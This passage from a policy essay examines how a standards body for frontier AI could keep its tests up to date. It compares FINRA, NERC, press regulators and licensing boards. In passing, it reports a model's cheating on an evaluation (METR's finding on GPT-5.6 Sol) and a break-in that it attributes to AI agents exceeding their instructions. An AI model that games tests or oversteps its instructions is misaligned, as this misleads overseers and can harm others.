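William Gaines, whose company EC published *The Vault of Horror*, lost some of his best-selling titles. John Goldwater of Archie Comics, a rival publisher, led the association behind the code, and Gaines suspected that his competitors had written it to ruin him. They certainly benefited, but politicians and parents had already singled out horror comics, so any code meant to calm them would probably have hurt EC most.

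The association first revised the code substantially in early 1971, more than 16 years after adopting it, and allowed vampires again. It still would not approve stories about drugs. That spring Marvel published a story warning against drug use in three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man*, at the request of the federal health department. The Code Authority refused its seal, Marvel sold the issues without it, and within months the association changed the rule.

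The seal mattered less as specialist comic shops replaced newsstands, because the shops didn't ask for it. Marvel left the scheme in 2001. The last two major publishers, DC and Archie, left in January 2011, and the code ended.

In both industries, members forced a revision by showing that they could sell without the seal. This is not a reliable way to revise AI safety tests, because a company that breaks with a standards body will usually want a looser rule, as the studios and Marvel did. Loosening was an improvement when the rule kept black and white actors from playing a couple. But an AI developer that sold a model well without a certificate would put pressure on the standards body to change its test whether or not the test was right.

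### What would have ended each delay

A different owner would have made the most difference to LIBOR and the least to the chemical limits. A government agency, OSHA, already ran the chemical limits and tried to replace them in bulk. The law required more analysis than OSHA could do, so only Congress could have made a general update practical. The PCAOB faced much weaker legal constraints and could have replaced its confirmation rule in 2011 if its members had made this a priority. An expiry date on the interim standards might have forced them to. A new procedure or a deadline wouldn't have helped much in Hollywood while the studios still wanted protection from censors.

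LIBOR comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. An accurate rate was plainly in the public interest, banks had a motive to distort it, regulators found messages proving that banks did so, and the banks' own association, the BBA, chose to keep the arrangement that let them. But the messages don't prove that the BBA meant its 2008 review to protect the manipulation.

The other charges are weaker. Companies probably skewed some of ACGIH's numbers, but a court case that unions helped to win kept most of the old limits in force. Accountants may have slowed a few of the PCAOB's changes but could not block them. The film and comics codes served the companies that ran them, and the comics code may have helped those companies against a competitor, EC, but public pressure had shaped both codes from the start.

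These cases are also a biased sample, because standards revised on schedule rarely attract lawsuits or historians. Even if American standards bodies had revised 99% of their roughly 32,000 standards on time in the early 1980s, 320 would have been late, and a writer could easily have found four disasters among those. To learn how common the problem is, researchers would have to draw a random sample of standards adopted in one year, say 2000, and measure how long each stayed in force after someone published good evidence against it.

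## What independent board members change

Nearly every plan for an AI standards body reserves some board seats for people who don't work for a developer. Independent members don't guarantee that the body will keep its standards up to date. Accountants never had a majority on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, and it still left audit rules from the 1990s in force for two decades.

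An independent board member's effect depends on whether they can judge complaints, vote on rules, start a revision, or control the staff and budget. A member who can only judge complaints can decide that a company failed the test but can't improve the test.

The power to vote on rules is easy to confuse with the power to propose revisions. Suppose a safety test is at strictness level 6. Independent members hold most of the votes and want level 9, but only a drafting committee of developers' employees can propose a change. If the committee proposes 7, the independent members will accept it, because 7 is closer to what they want than 6. If it proposes 5, they will vote it down. If it proposes nothing, the test stays at 6. If the independent members could propose their own draft, they could pass level 9.

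Giving independent board members a vote protects mainly against capture, because it lets them stop developers from loosening a test. To prevent tests from going unrevised, they also need the power to start a revision. Both powers are less useful without some control over staff and money, because members who can't order a study have to rely on what developers tell them.

### The reform of FINRA's predecessor

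The best-documented attempt to fix a self-regulatory body with new board seats was at the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007. In the 1990s the NASD both regulated brokers and owned the Nasdaq stock market.

Nasdaq relied on dealers called market makers, who offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest possible spread should have been 12.5 cents.

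William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 similar stocks on other American exchanges, using data from 1991. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), they reported that for 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the spread, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth of a dollar. The average Nasdaq stock had 11 market makers, any of whom could have won business by quoting a better price, so Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion.

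Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco Systems and Microsoft suddenly began quoting odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris showed in a follow-up paper.

In its 1996 report, the SEC found that by 1990 the NASD had known of facts that pointed to a pricing convention among dealers. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had expressly agreed to the convention, but some dealers harassed or refused to trade with others who broke it. The NASD worried mostly that Nasdaq would lose listings to the New York Stock Exchange because of wide spreads, and it did not properly investigate whether its members were breaking the rules.

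Outsiders already sat on the NASD's board. Its by-laws reserved places for investors and for companies that issued shares, but guaranteed member firms a majority. Committees below the board held much of the power. District committees of brokers decided whom to charge, judged the cases and chose which firms could join. In New York, committees drawn largely from market-making firms delayed applications from firms likely to trade actively through an automatic system for small orders, which many market makers disliked. The Trading Committee, which drafted the rules on trading, also consisted mostly of market makers.

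In November 1994 the NASD asked Warren Rudman, a former senator, to lead a review of its structure. In September 1995 his committee recommended putting the market and the regulator into separate subsidiaries and giving the public at least half the seats on the boards of the NASD and both subsidiaries. It also concluded that the Trading Committee had filled a gap left by a board that could not oversee the market.

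The NASD adopted most of this in 1996, though its new majority was "non-industry", a broader term than "public". Under the plan the SEC approved that July, the main board would have 9 to 13 members, most of them non-industry, but only two had to be public. Employees of Nasdaq-listed companies counted as non-industry (Federal Register, 1996). They weren't neutral, but listed companies want their shares to be cheap to trade, so on spreads these employees may have been more useful than people with no stake.

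The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996, and the NASD agreed to further changes. Legally trained hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases, although industry members would keep a majority on each panel. Staff would be more independent of members, and internal auditors would report directly to the board. The NASD also agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and more enforcement staff.

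The new seats probably explain little of the improvement that followed. Spreads in the best-known stocks fell in May 1994, two years before the board changed. Another large fall came in 1997, when rules that the SEC wrote itself began requiring dealers to display customers' orders that beat their own quotes. Michael Barclay and colleagues estimated in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (1999) that spreads fell by about 30% under these rules.

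Outside pressure also helped bring about the board reform. The NASD appointed Rudman after the study came out and investors sued, at about the time the SEC opened its formal inquiry. The new members may have kept the NASD from returning to its old habits once the publicity faded, but nobody can measure that effect because we don't know how the NASD would have acted under the same pressure with its old board.

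### FINRA's board today

FINRA's website lists 22 governors: 11 public, 10 industry and the chief executive. Thomas counts 12 public governors. A FINRA press release from early 2026 also gives 12, but its figures add up to 23 even though it describes a 22-member board. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows for 22 to 25 governors, so the number of public seats can change.

The 11 public governors make up exactly half of the board. If the chief executive sided with the industry governors, the vote would be tied.

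FINRA's member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. Scott Curtis, an industry governor from the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, currently chairs the board. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker, but they may have had one in the past. One is a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and another is a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Three others used to be senior securities regulators.

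These people know how brokers work, which is useful. But if the two former executives agreed with the industry on an issue, the industry's position would have 12 votes before the chief executive voted. There is no evidence that they vote this way, but the possibility shows how little margin an 11-to-10 split provides.

### Lay members of Britain's press regulators

Britain's Press Complaints Commission (PCC) gave outsiders a majority but little control over its rules. Newspapers and magazines set it up in 1991 to handle complaints from the public and paid for it. In its last years, ten of its 17 members were lay people and seven were editors. The members decided whether a publication had broken the Editors' Code of Practice. A separate committee of editors wrote the code, and the PCC ratified it. A finance body run by publishers raised the money and chose the PCC's chair.

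Much like the independent members in the example, the lay members could therefore object to a draft but depended on editors to write one. Editors sometimes tightened the code, as they did within months of the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997, when photographers' pursuit of her had caused public outrage. Without that kind of pressure, the lay members had no easy way to start a revision.

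The PCC's worst failure was its handling of phone hacking, which its code already forbade. In 2007 a court jailed a *News of the World* reporter and a private investigator for intercepting phone messages. Two years later *The Guardian* reported that the practice had been far more widespread. The PCC looked into it, announced in November 2009 that it had found no new evidence of this, and criticised *The Guardian*'s reporting. It had to withdraw its findings in July 2011, as the scale of the hacking became clear. The lay majority had no power to compel evidence and no team of investigators, so it relied heavily on what the publisher told it.

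Lord Justice Leveson, who led a public inquiry into the press, concluded in his 2012 report that the Press Complaints Commission handled complaints but was not really a regulator. He recommended a new body with a mostly independent board and no serving editors on it. The board would be responsible for the code, advised by a committee that could include editors. The board could also start its own investigations and fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover, capped at £1 million.

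Most large publishers set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) in 2014 instead of adopting Leveson's whole plan. Seven of its 12 board members are independent. IPSO can investigate serious failures and impose fines of up to £1 million, though it fined nobody in its first ten years. A separate committee still controls the code, and now has ten editors, three lay members, and IPSO's chair and chief executive. The five members who aren't editors can propose changes and argue for them, but the editors can outvote them two to one.

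### What studies of licensing boards have found

Single cases can't show what independent members usually do. American states offer a larger sample, with more than 1,700 boards that license occupations from medicine to hairdressing. About 85% of these boards must by law have a majority of licence holders, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Many also have public members, whose numbers vary from state to state. Economists have used this variation to look for effects since at least 1989, when Elizabeth Graddy and Michael Nichol published *Public Members on Occupational Licensing Boards*.

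Medical boards provide some of the better data because they record how often they discipline doctors. Economists compared state boards between 1993 and 2003, taking account of each board's size, staff, budget and independence from the state government. Boards that were larger, had more staff or had more organisational independence disciplined doctors more often. Public members made no detectable difference. Other researchers have linked non-physician members to more frequent severe penalties, so the effect of public members is still uncertain, but both sets of findings suggest that staffing matters.

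Discipline rates are also an imperfect measure of how well a board works. A board might punish more doctors because it is stricter or because its state has more bad doctors. A board that catches problems early might need to punish fewer.

*A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) measures how far licence holders and people from cosmetology schools control each state's board for hairdressing and beauty work. The training required for a licence is a barrier to entry, and the schools have an interest in it because they earn tuition. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for looser licensing, reports that states require about 340 days of training on average where these groups dominate boards least, and 435 days, or 28% more, where they dominate completely.

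This is only a correlation. A strong industry lobby could have won both the board seats and the long training requirement from the same legislature, in which case adding public members later might change nothing. A more convincing study would compare how requirements changed in states that added public seats with how they changed over the same years in states that did not.

Even a well-designed study of this kind would be only a rough guide for AI. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, describes licensing as tending to raise prices and shut out willing workers, with doubtful effects on quality. A public member of a licensing board therefore does good mostly by resisting strict rules, whereas one on an AI board would often need to push for stricter rules. That takes more technical knowledge and a willingness to delay a popular product.

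Some public members barely take part. The Badger Institute, a free-market think tank in Wisconsin, reviewed the minutes of that state's boards and found that the few public members often missed meetings. Others may serve with colleagues chosen by the industry. Slivinski's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* reports that in dozens of states the governor must pick a board's industry members from a list supplied by the professional association. Slivinski and the Badger Institute generally want less licensing, so they have a reason to look for failures, but anyone can check attendance records and appointment laws.

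### Balance rules and the cost of taking part

Many American standards committees use a balance rule instead of independent members. ANSI asks standards developers to sort committee members into interest groups, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. No group should hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee, or a majority on any other committee. This spreads influence among people with different interests without requiring anyone to be neutral.

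The categories would be hard to apply to AI. Amazon uses AI throughout its business, so it could plausibly ask for a seat as a user, but it also owns a stake in Anthropic. A committee with four developers, four business customers and four members of the public would look balanced, but if two of the customers had invested in developers, six of the 12 members would have a financial interest in developers' earnings. To deal with this, a standards body could classify members by their largest financial interest instead of their job.

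Reserving a seat for a consumer group doesn't ensure that the group has someone to fill it. ANSI requires standards developers to seek participants from missing interest groups, but those people still have to accept. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, gets nearly all its funding from the EU and the European Free Trade Association. In the United States, the NFPA reimburses much of the travel cost of public inspectors who sit on its committees. Companies don't need such help because sending an engineer is an ordinary business expense.

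An AI body could afford to pay independent members for their time. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests updating the body's tests perhaps every quarter. If each update took an independent member three weeks, that would be 12 weeks a year. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, so those 12 weeks would be worth about $230,000. Eight such members would cost less than $2 million a year, a small fraction of INPO's budget.

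Paying independent board members could create a new dependence on the industry if they needed its approval to keep the job. One long, non-renewable term would reduce that risk. They would also need their own staff, because finding what a draft leaves out takes longer than reading it.

### The boards proposed for AI

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In his essay, however, he asks only for a board that "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", without giving them a majority or explaining who would choose them. The essay is better on how tests would be revised. Hassabis wants the body to drop outdated tests and, although developers would help write the early ones, eventually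 write its own without them.

Thomas gives the most detailed design. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each appointing one. A mostly independent committee would nominate candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the government supervisor could veto any candidate. Thomas thinks this would produce independent governors the industry respects.

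It would also let the industry keep out people it feared. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, any three industry governors could reject a candidate. If they kept rejecting candidates as independent governors' terms ended, two vacancies would turn the 7–5 majority into a tie, and a third would put the industry ahead by 5 to 4 without anyone having to be persuaded to change a vote.

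This flaw is fairly easy to fix. Departing governors could stay until someone replaced them, as FINRA's elected governors do. That would remove most of the gain from blocking candidates, though a lenient governor might then stay too long. The statute could instead let the supervisor fill a vacant seat after, say, 90 days, but this would give the government more influence over the board. Thomas wants to limit that influence and would also let only the board remove governors.

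Under Thomas's plan, governors would approve rules and hear enforcement appeals, but they would not propose rules or start enforcement cases. Technical staff would draft the tests with help from employees on loan from developers. Pressure to revise the tests would come from the supervisor, which could write its own rule if the standards body missed a deadline. If SAFA's founders copied Thomas's board without a supervisor, its independent members could still reject bad revisions, but years might pass before staff drafted a better test.

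| Body | Who judges complaints | Who votes on rules | Who can start a revision | Who controls staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | Committees of brokers | Board with an industry majority | Mostly industry committees | Board with an industry majority |
| NASD after the reform | Panels with an industry majority | Board with a non-industry majority | Board and more balanced committees | Board with a non-industry majority |
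| PCC | Lay majority | Editors; the PCC ratified | Editors | Publishers controlled the money |
| IPSO | Lay majority | Mostly editors; IPSO ratifies | Committee with an editors' majority | Independent majority, with publishers' money |
| Thomas's AI body | Adjudicators, with appeal to the board | Board with an independent majority | Technical staff or the supervisor | Board; the supervisor approves the budget |

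An AI standards body could close this gap by letting a minority of its independent members, perhaps three of seven, order the staff to draft a revised test. The full board would still decide whether to adopt it. This would burden developers little when the existing test is sound, since the board could reject the draft. It would also make delay more visible, because members who wanted to delay would have to vote against a specific improvement.

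The Council on Foreign Relations article doubts that any arrangement of seats is enough. It warns of "composition drift", in which public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and shift the board's attention away from the public's priorities. A governor might join with no ties to the industry, then start advising an investment fund or hoping for a job at a developer, and the board would still have the same number of independent seats on paper.

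The article gives no example of a board that drifted in this way, and its claim that board composition alone has never delivered independence is too sweeping to prove. But the mechanism is plausible, and the NASD faced a similar dispute soon after its reform. An auditor appointed under the SEC settlement objected that the NASD counted outside directors of brokerage firms as public members. One public governor, Elaine Chao, had joined the board of Raymond James Financial in November 1998. The NASD replied that its by-laws, which the SEC had approved, allowed this.

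The article proposes dividing the work instead. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, developers would fund shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This would give independent people control of staff and budget, the power that the PCC's lay members most clearly lacked. The difficulty is finding enough outside money every year to keep specialists from taking better-paid jobs at the companies whose models they test.

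### Who would count as independent

A rule that barred everyone with a past tie to a developer would exclude many of the people Hassabis seems to want. Five researchers shared the 2018 and 2024 Turing Awards for work on neural networks and reinforcement learning, the methods behind current AI. Three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, had worked for Google or Meta.

The NASD's 1996 definition used a time limit, counting people as part of the industry if they had worked for a broker in the previous three years. Hinton left Google in May 2023, so an equivalent rule for AI would have classed him as an outsider since May 2026. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and would count as part of the industry until the end of 2028, even if he had not started his own AI company.

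Employment is probably the easiest tie to check, but it may not be the most important. A researcher who left a developer four years ago might still own $5 million of its shares. If a stricter test delayed a launch and cut the company's value by 2%, the researcher would lose $100,000. An academic who has never worked for a developer may still depend on one for research grants, free computing power or early access to models. The NASD's definition also covered anyone who had recently done paid work for the NASD itself. A similar rule would keep an AI standards body from treating its own consultants as independent.

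The people reportedly under consideration for SAFA show how common such ties are. 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, as another possible scientific adviser alongside Paul Christiano. Both used to work at OpenAI. Having worked there doesn't prevent someone from criticising the company, since METR has published findings that were awkward for developers, including its report of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and a formal definition of independence would have to account for that.

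Thomas would ease the shortage by choosing governors mainly for judgment and skill at adversarial oversight. He argues that they need to understand AI but should be more like activist investors than eminent academics. That would open the seats to people such as bank supervisors, hospital security chiefs and retired judges. Most would have fewer ties to developers but would depend more on staff to tell them whether a test was any good. If those staff were on loan from developers, the board could meet every definition of independence and still get its technical advice from the industry.

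The body would keep more experts available if its conflict-of-interest rules were stricter for some decisions than for others. Someone who owned shares in a developer could advise on how to design a test but not vote on the pass mark. A governor who had recently worked for Google could help write general rules but not judge complaints against Google, or probably against its closest competitors. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, that might exclude the governor from nearly every complaint, so the body would need some judges with no recent ties to any of them.

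## What a government supervisor with power over the rules changes

Independent board members can vote down a bad draft, but someone still has to make the body write a good one. Thomas gives that job to a government supervisor. SAFA has no such supervisor because the White House plan stalled. Three federal agencies already supervise private rule-makers, each with different powers. The SEC supervises FINRA. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the electricity grid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a non-profit company that Congress put in charge of doping and racetrack safety rules in 2020.

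### What each supervisor can do

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a rule | Yes; silence past the time limit counts as approval | Yes, with no time limit in the statute | Yes, within 60 days |
| Reject a rule | Yes | Yes, by sending it back | Yes, recommending changes within 30 days |
| Order a proposal on a subject | No express power | Yes | No express power |
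| Set a deadline for that proposal | No express power | Yes | No express power |
| Write the rule itself | Yes | No | Yes, since December 2022 |

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. Extensions can bring the total to 240 days, and if the SEC misses the limit, the rule counts as approved. FINRA's interpretations of its existing rules take effect as soon as it files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An AI standards body could divide its work the same way, replacing leaked questions at once but waiting for approval before changing a pass mark. That approval could still take 240 days, more than twice as long as METR's enlarged task set lasted.

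FERC is better placed to start a revision. The U.S. Code lets it order NERC to propose a standard that "addresses a specific matter", on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) also lets FERC set a deadline. But FERC can't write the standard itself. If it rejects NERC's proposal, it has to send the proposal back and wait for another.

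Thomas slightly overstates the limits on FERC by saying it can't impose consequences for an inadequate answer. The U.S. Code lets FERC take whatever action is "necessary or appropriate" to make NERC comply with an order, and in an extreme case FERC could withdraw NERC's certification. But FERC would then have to find another organisation able to run the standards for the whole grid, so NERC has little reason to fear losing its certification over one weak draft.

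### How the grid's rules became mandatory

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and its rules were voluntary for almost 40 years. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while the alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, was broken. The failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

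A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules, but nobody could fine them for it. The task force recommended making the rules mandatory. An earlier House bill, introduced in 2001, would have let FERC approve mandatory standards, but it never became law.

After the blackout, Congress finally adopted the idea in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. FERC certified NERC in July 2006. The following March, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed. FERC also ordered revisions from the start, telling NERC to improve 56 of those 83. The standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

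NERC has a board of independent trustees because the law requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own and use the grid. But industry experts draft most of the standards, which then need two-thirds approval in a ballot weighted across ten groups, mostly from the industry. In 2010 FERC objected that this vote could block a standard FERC had ordered, and told NERC to change its procedures. NERC gave its board a way to bypass a failed ballot in such cases, which the board first used in August 2024.

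### The warnings about cold weather

In early February 2011, a cold spell hit Texas and its neighbours. On the main Texas grid, 210 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start. Over three days, power cuts affected 4.4 million customers across the region.

In a joint report that August, the staffs of FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners inspect and maintain their freeze protection before each winter. They noted that no state, regional or NERC standard directly required this, so each owner decided how well to prepare. Texas regulators had made similar recommendations after a freeze in 1989, and some of the plants that failed in that freeze failed again in 2011.

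NERC considered a mandatory standard but settled for a voluntary guideline. More plants froze in January 2014 and January 2018. In July 2019, a second joint report recommended a mandatory standard. NERC began to draft one and was still drafting it in February 2021.

That month's storm was much worse. At the lowest point, on 15 February, Texas operators had cut 20,000 megawatts of demand to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Texas officially attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold, and some estimates based on excess deaths are more than twice as high. The blackout left many people without heat during the coldest week in decades, though it did not cause all of these deaths.

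NERC's reliability standards apply in Texas, as they do in every state except Alaska and Hawaii, even though the Texas grid has few connections to the rest of the country and FERC doesn't regulate most of its electricity prices. Nine and a half years after the first joint report, generators still had no mandatory winter standard.

A standard would not have prevented the whole disaster. FERC and NERC later attributed about 44% of the generator failures across the region to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. NERC has no authority over gas wells and pipelines. A weak standard that required only a written plan might also have left many plants unprotected. But freezing equipment was the largest single cause, and the 2011 report had warned about it.

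### Four standards in four years

NERC then moved quickly. Its winter rules carry the prefix EOP, for emergency preparedness and operations.

| Standard | FERC approved it | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 | August 2021 | April 2023 | Owners must have a winter plan, inspect equipment and train staff |
| EOP-012-1 | February 2023 | Never; its successor replaced it first | Plants must be able to run at a specified low temperature |
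| EOP-012-2 | June 2024 | October 2024 | Narrower grounds for exemption |
| EOP-012-3 | September 2025 | October 2025 | Clearer exemptions, which NERC or its regional bodies must check |

EOP-012-1 defined the temperature for each plant as the level that local hourly temperatures from December to February had fallen below only 0.2% of the time since 2000, or roughly four hours a winter on average. New plants would have to be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours and existing ones for one hour. Owners of plants that couldn't would have to draw up a plan for correcting the problem.

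FERC approved EOP-012-1 but thought it too easy to avoid. An owner could claim exemption on technical, commercial or operational grounds, and the standard largely let the owner judge whether those grounds applied. FERC gave NERC 12 months to write objective criteria, and NERC filed its revision exactly a year later. In June 2024 FERC approved that version too, but decided that the exemptions were still too vague and gave NERC another nine months. Because FERC approved each version while ordering a better one, plants didn't have to wait for the final wording.

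These orders clearly improved the standard's text, but how much they improved the grid is less certain. Generators performed better in the cold spells of January 2024 and January 2025, but Texas had also passed its own weatherproofing law in 2021, and the later storms were less severe there. FERC's orders also caused only part of the new urgency, since 246 deaths had made it difficult for anyone in the industry to oppose a standard.

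### Why FERC waited

FERC could have ordered a winter standard right after the 2011 report, as it later did for other dangers. In April 2013, gunmen shot at an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers without causing a major blackout. After the *Wall Street Journal* drew attention to the attack, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to write a physical security standard within 90 days, and NERC met the deadline. In July 2016, according to Troutman Energy Report, FERC gave NERC a year to write a standard on the security of the computer equipment that utilities buy.

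FERC therefore had the power and knew how to use it. It has never fully explained publicly why it did not order a standard for winter, but two things probably contributed. Under the statute, FERC "may" order a standard, so it could wait without breaking the law. NERC's guideline also made it look as if someone had dealt with the problem.

Divided authority between Washington and the states was another obstacle. The law forbids FERC to order new power plants or set standards for whether a region has enough of them, so it may have seemed natural to leave the condition of Texas plants to Texas. Texas responded to the 2011 outages mainly by requiring reports on how plants were preparing. Each government could reasonably think the other was better placed to act.

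Plant owners also had a financial reason to prefer a guideline. They would pay for insulation every year to prevent losses in a storm that might come once a decade, and most of those losses would fall on their customers. This does not explain why FERC accepted a guideline. FERC imposed costly rules on the same industry in other areas, so the delay looks more like a failure to revise the rules than regulatory capture.

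A severe winter also attracts attention for only a few weeks. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a supervisor might order a new test after a widely reported break-in but do nothing while an existing test slowly stops measuring the strongest models.

### Why the Constitution requires a supervisor with real control

SAFA can write voluntary tests without a supervisor, but if Congress made those tests binding, the Constitution would require the government to keep control of them. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private body the final say over rules that bind other people.

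Two Supreme Court cases about coal show roughly how much power Congress can give an industry to regulate itself. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or modify them.

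The horseracing authority tested that limit again. The FTC approved its safety rules in March 2022 (*Order Approving the Racetrack Safety Rule*, 2022), and they took effect that July. In November the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise, and it could not write its own rules, except temporary emergency ones. The Fifth Circuit (2024) recounted in a later opinion that the authority's rule-making had been "not subordinate" to the FTC.

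Congress responded about six weeks later, on 29 December 2022, by giving the FTC power to abolish, add to or modify the authority's rules, much as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's. This fix came far faster than the one workers got after OSHA lost in court. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended law agree that its rulemaking arrangement is constitutional.

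The courts still disagree about enforcement. The horseracing authority can investigate people, search premises and impose fines before the FTC becomes involved. The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC can control this well enough by writing rules about how the authority does it. The FTC's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Oversight* (2024) added oversight provisions, but the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again in June 2026, reasoning that later review comes too late for someone who has already been investigated or suspended. It also noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, deregister FINRA and remove its directors, while the FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing authority. FBT Gibbons expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

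The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would seem to put NERC's standards at risk because FERC can't edit them. But FERC can reject a standard that it thinks unreasonable or against the public interest, which gives it much more discretion than the FTC had in 2022. An AI supervisor with both FERC's discretion and the SEC's power to edit would be legally safer than one with either alone.

FINRA has had to give the government more control over its most severe penalty, expulsion. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a broker challenged a fast-track procedure under which FINRA could have expelled it before the SEC considered the merits. The federal appeals court in Washington held in a preliminary ruling that this was probably unconstitutional, because expulsion could put a broker out of business before anyone in government had looked at the case. The court did not stop FINRA's proceedings, though one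 judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, reports that FINRA then changed its rules and that a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026.

If a private AI standards body withdrew a model's certificate and the developer appealed, the developer would want to keep selling the model until the government had reviewed the decision. A similar delay with an ordinary broker may lose some customers money, but the harm could be far greater with a model that can help make a pathogen. The government supervisor should therefore be able to order a temporary halt itself, using evidence from the private body, on published grounds and with a quick hearing in court.

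### Two objections to copying FINRA

Some critics think closer supervision would not be enough. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant federal power to be appointed in certain ways, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's officials enforce federal securities law, but nobody in government appoints them.

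If the Supreme Court accepted this argument, having the SEC approve more of FINRA's decisions might not save FINRA, because the objection is to who does the work. The government could appoint the board, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. But Thomas wants a private board to protect AI rules from politics, because he believes the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan considers that private control illegal. FINRA continues to operate for now, so the argument is a risk rather than a settled obstacle.

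The Cato Institute objects on more practical grounds that a private body the government leaves alone can move quickly, but exercises public power without enough accountability. If the government supervises it closely, the body acquires the approvals and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato cites the history of the SEC, whose chairman William Douglas once said that government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" while the stock exchanges governed themselves. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and penalties, and self-regulation became steadily more like federal regulation.

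Experience with the electric grid suggests that government approval need not cause most of the delay. FERC took about two months to approve EOP-011-2 and between three and a half and five and a half months to approve each of its successors. Reviews of that length are still too slow for some AI tests. But NERC had already spent about two years preparing EOP-011-2, and for eight years before that nobody had ordered it to begin, so shortening FERC's review to one day would have done almost nothing to help Texas in 2021.

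Cato would split the work among several private bodies, each answering to an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the threshold for frontier models and the minimum testing standard.

Dividing supervision among specialist bodies would give each supervisor more relevant knowledge, but some dangers would not clearly belong to any of them. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyber incident, but the underlying problem was that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions. Plants in Texas went unprotected partly because Texas and the federal government could each leave the job to the other. Someone would need a clear duty to deal with whatever the specialist bodies missed.

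### An order, a deadline and a fallback rule

Thomas wants deadlines and fallback rules that would combine FERC's powers with the SEC's. He expects developers to cooperate because they would rather write the rule themselves.

The nine members of the committee now prefer strictness levels from 3 to 11, and they can't find the six votes needed to raise a test from level 6. Suppose the supervisor will impose level 9 if they fail to agree. A draft at level 8 would then pass, because the six members who prefer levels 3 to 8 would all rather have 8 than 9. Without the threat, members would compare 8 with the current 6, and only four would clearly prefer 8.

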